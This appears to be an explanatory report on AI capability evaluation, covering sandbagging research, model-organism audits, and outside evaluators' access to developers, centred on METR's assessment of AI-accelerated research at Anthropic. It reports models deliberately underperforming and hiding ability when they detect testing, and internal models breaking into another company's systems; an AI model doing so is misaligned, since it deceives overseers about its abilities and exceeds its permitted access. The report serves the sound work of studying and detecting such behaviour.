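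These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the model could tell them apart and the supervisor was very weak, the combined method recovered only 36% of performance in mathematics instead of 88%, and 60% in science instead of 99%. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly in training and still underperform in real use. A sound score from training is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but not on how well it will perform in real use.

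### Looking inside, and looking for real cases

Someone with the weights can also try to switch off the underperformance. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three small open models with four kinds of lock. They found that whether the model will underperform is encoded in early layers, along a single direction in its internal states, and that a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. Resetting that direction to its honest value at one layer in between restored the full ability. The researchers had installed the locks themselves, so they knew what honest behaviour looked like. Probes can also be used to detect sandbagging, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that their success varies from model to model.

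There is less evidence of sandbagging outside the laboratory. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that the AI Security Institute searched its own past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though some models showed signs of recognising that they were in a test, and some gave soft refusals. This is reassuring about crude sandbagging, but a search for overt signs would have missed Cedar. The institute has also found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS.

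In a few cases, models have underperformed without being told to. Mahran cites a 2024 study of two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, which seem to have held back to pursue a goal they had picked up in training. In the study by Tice and colleagues, Mistral Large was told to do its best, but found a developer's note that gave it a reason to score low. It solved about two thirds of 30 school mathematics problems. It solved all of them in two runs with noise, and also returned to full performance when the researchers removed a remark about monitoring from its instructions. The situations were artificial and the models are now old, so these cases show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is today.

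Crude sandbagging can leave statistical traces. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that a small model told to underperform on multiple-choice questions chose option E or F 58% of the time. But according to the study, a more sophisticated model could imitate both a normal spread of answers and a normal score.

### What the training history can rule out

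The testers in the auditing game knew nothing about how the models had been trained, and they were not allowed to work out which original model each one came from. With that information, they could have run Llama 3.3 70B, the original model for both Cedar and Oak, on the same tasks and seen the shortfall. They would also have known that Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

A developer normally has this information about its own models. If its records are complete, it can rule out that its staff trained a model to underperform on purpose. An outsider cannot do this without seeing the records. The developer can also look for accidental causes. Taylor and colleagues suggest two: a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, and training that stops a model from refusing openly but leaves it underperforming quietly.

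If an earlier version of the model passed a test that the current one fails, the ability existed at some point. But the developer still has to find out whether the current version has lost the ability or is hiding it. Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to confirm a real loss, so their rules limited how far an honest model's score could fall below the original's.

A model's history helps least when nobody intended the underperformance. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version without the problem to compare it with, and nobody can read all its training data to check for text that might have taught it to respond badly to some rare phrase. It may also have underperformed throughout training. Bergemann and colleagues cite work showing that models can avoid trying an approach during reinforcement learning, so that training cannot reward it. The developer's logs would then look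 like those of a model that could not learn the task.

Developers can get around this problem by testing for sandbagging on a task where they already know what the model can do. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses ordinary data analysis, with a note that presents each question as part of a test for dangerous capabilities. The researchers also train the model on invented documents that make the note more believable. If the model then does worse than usual, this suggests it would sandbag on a real test of dangerous capabilities. If its score does not change, it may have no such tendency, or it may not have believed the note.

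## What developers hold in practice, and how outside evaluators reach it

A developer has several things that an outside evaluator usually lacks, including the training history that could expose a sandbagging model. Most of these would raise an outsider's estimate of what the model can do, but some would lower it.

### Which way each kind of information moves an estimate

| What the developer holds | Error it can correct | Likely effect on an outside estimate |
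|---|---|---|
| Training data | Crediting the model with answers it had already seen; missing abilities nobody thought to test | Either |
| Weights | Missing ability that prompts do not bring out | Raises it |
| In-house scaffolds and settings | Testing with a weaker setup than the developer's own | Raises it |
| Unreleased versions | Mistaking refusals for inability; judging the developer by its older models | Raises it |
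| Internal results | Lucky or unlucky runs; faulty tasks | Either |

An estimate of a model's capability should be lowered if evaluations have leaked into its training data. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with a review by one of its own Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review pointed out that some evaluations had leaked in this way, and Anthropic called the criticism fair. Information about training data can also raise an estimate. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who know how much of the data covers dangerous topics can predict what a model may have learned and design tests for it.

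An evaluator with access to the weights can do the kind of training that exposed Cedar in the auditing game. Even partial access, such as access to output probabilities, can make an estimate more precise. An evaluator who can see that a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% does not have to estimate that number by asking the question dozens of times.

Internal results help outside evaluators more when the developer shares them in detail. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. That ruled out a serious conflict, but METR could not tell whether OpenAI's results were slightly higher or lower. Full reports would also let evaluators see whether a developer had published only the results it got with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

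### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it to define three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see some internal states and output probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
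| AL3 | Also change internal states and choose what training rewards | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

At AL1, evaluators can still get much more than customers do, such as a version of the model without refusal training, snapshots from different stages of training, and the model's unedited reasoning. But they cannot fine-tune the model, so the lower bound they establish may be well below its real ability.

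The length of access also affects evaluators' estimates. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build new scaffolds or rerun failed tests. More time can also lower an estimate, because an evaluator can check whether a surprising success repeats.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

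In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold acceleration. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

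KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The phrase "not yet twice as fast" was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

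The review was part of a larger investigation, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. They also saw forecasts for future models and interviewed employees. Most of the staff involved came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

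The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

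METR said the estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

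### What the internal data changed

Anthropic's safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. The difference is well within METR's margin of error. Adding the unreleased models had more effect on the shape of the trend. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models made this hard to maintain. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

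Internal data raised the estimate here, but it could have lowered it. Suppose a developer's best public model scored 100 last October and 110 this August, a gain of one point a month. If the developer had an unreleased model that scored 111 this October, its best score would be higher than outsiders thought, but its rate of improvement would be lower, at 0.92 points a month. The growth rate among public models is therefore not a lower bound on the developer's true growth rate, even though the best public score is a lower bound on the developer's best score.

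METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed data arrived.

Some internal evidence is also poor. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate very little weight, because people had answered quickly and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had already objected, in its review of Anthropic's previous risk report from February, that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it.

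This is a single, unusual case. Anthropic invited METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so a finding of acceleration is less surprising than it would be at a company picked at random. METR also measured a rate of progress, not the highest level one model could reach on a test. The case shows that internal data can substantially change an outside view, but not how often that happens or whether outsiders usually guess too low.

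In response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported sharing many of METR's conclusions and promised a company analysis that would address Anthropic's safety policy. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's Ajeya Cotra had already written that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, but Anthropic did not accept that its current models were enough to meet it.

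### A conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish justified them by saying that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is plausible, but it also favours Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted evidence it covers.

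METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers who see only the conclusion cannot try another interpretation.

Readers who can't see the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion can't easily combine that conclusion with other evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely, and two trustworthy evaluators who also started at 50% each report that it is now 80% likely. If both relied on the same hidden data, the reader should settle on 80%. If their data were independent, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. To choose between these figures, the reader needs to know whether the evaluators relied on the same data.

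Some redactions do less damage. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions and thought that publishing the missing text would not have much improved the public's understanding. But readers may not always know that something is missing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving several developers, METR explicitly noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Participating developers could also withdraw at any time.

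A developer can sometimes publish a less detailed version of something instead of removing it. Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from its August report. The Claude model that reviewed the report argued for including a less detailed version of the incident, which it considered among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to longer-term arrangements that give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The table compares the terms of these arrangements with those of METR's earlier assessment.

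| Arrangement | Who has access | What the developer can remove from publications |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October | METR staff, for 11 weeks | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic, announced October 15 | Six METR employees | Customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture |
| OpenAI, announced in mid-November | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each within an agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for delays |

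CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't need approval to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can also say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

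The new terms with METR are much narrower than those for the earlier assessment. It is unclear whether they would have kept more of the evidence public, because some causes of faster research might count as model architecture.

Evaluators working inside the company may not see everything either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two earlier trials. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Both trials focused mainly on safeguards and behaviour, so they did little to establish the most a model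 could do.

The paper recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers should be able to redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators should state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

### What the rules ask for

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what likely misusers could manage. They also have to ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

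The Code requires those outsiders to have "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, a developer could follow "best practice" without letting an evaluator fine-tune the model or see its internal states.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors for catastrophic risks. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks only compliance with the law, and a developer could comply even if its models' abilities were poorly measured. At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary agreement with the White House to undergo independent evaluations.

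### Arguments over wider access

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access would help evaluators find dangerous abilities they now miss and avoid reporting ones the model doesn't have. It would also give the public more reason to trust a developer's claims. For example, outsiders who can keep testing the same version of a model can tell if the developer published only its best runs.

The main argument against giving outside evaluators deeper access is security. Someone who can see output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and fuller access could help a thief recover the weights. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it for a cyberattack, or leak methods for getting past safeguards. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally reveal one company's secrets to another. Supervising evaluators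 also takes staff time and can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run experiments there. Some of the more ambitious technical solutions still need to become cheaper and easier to use.

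McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is a reason to limit what evaluators publish, but it doesn't necessarily justify limiting what they see. A developer could show its evidence to two independent teams and let each publish its conclusion. If the teams disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without seeing the company's secrets.
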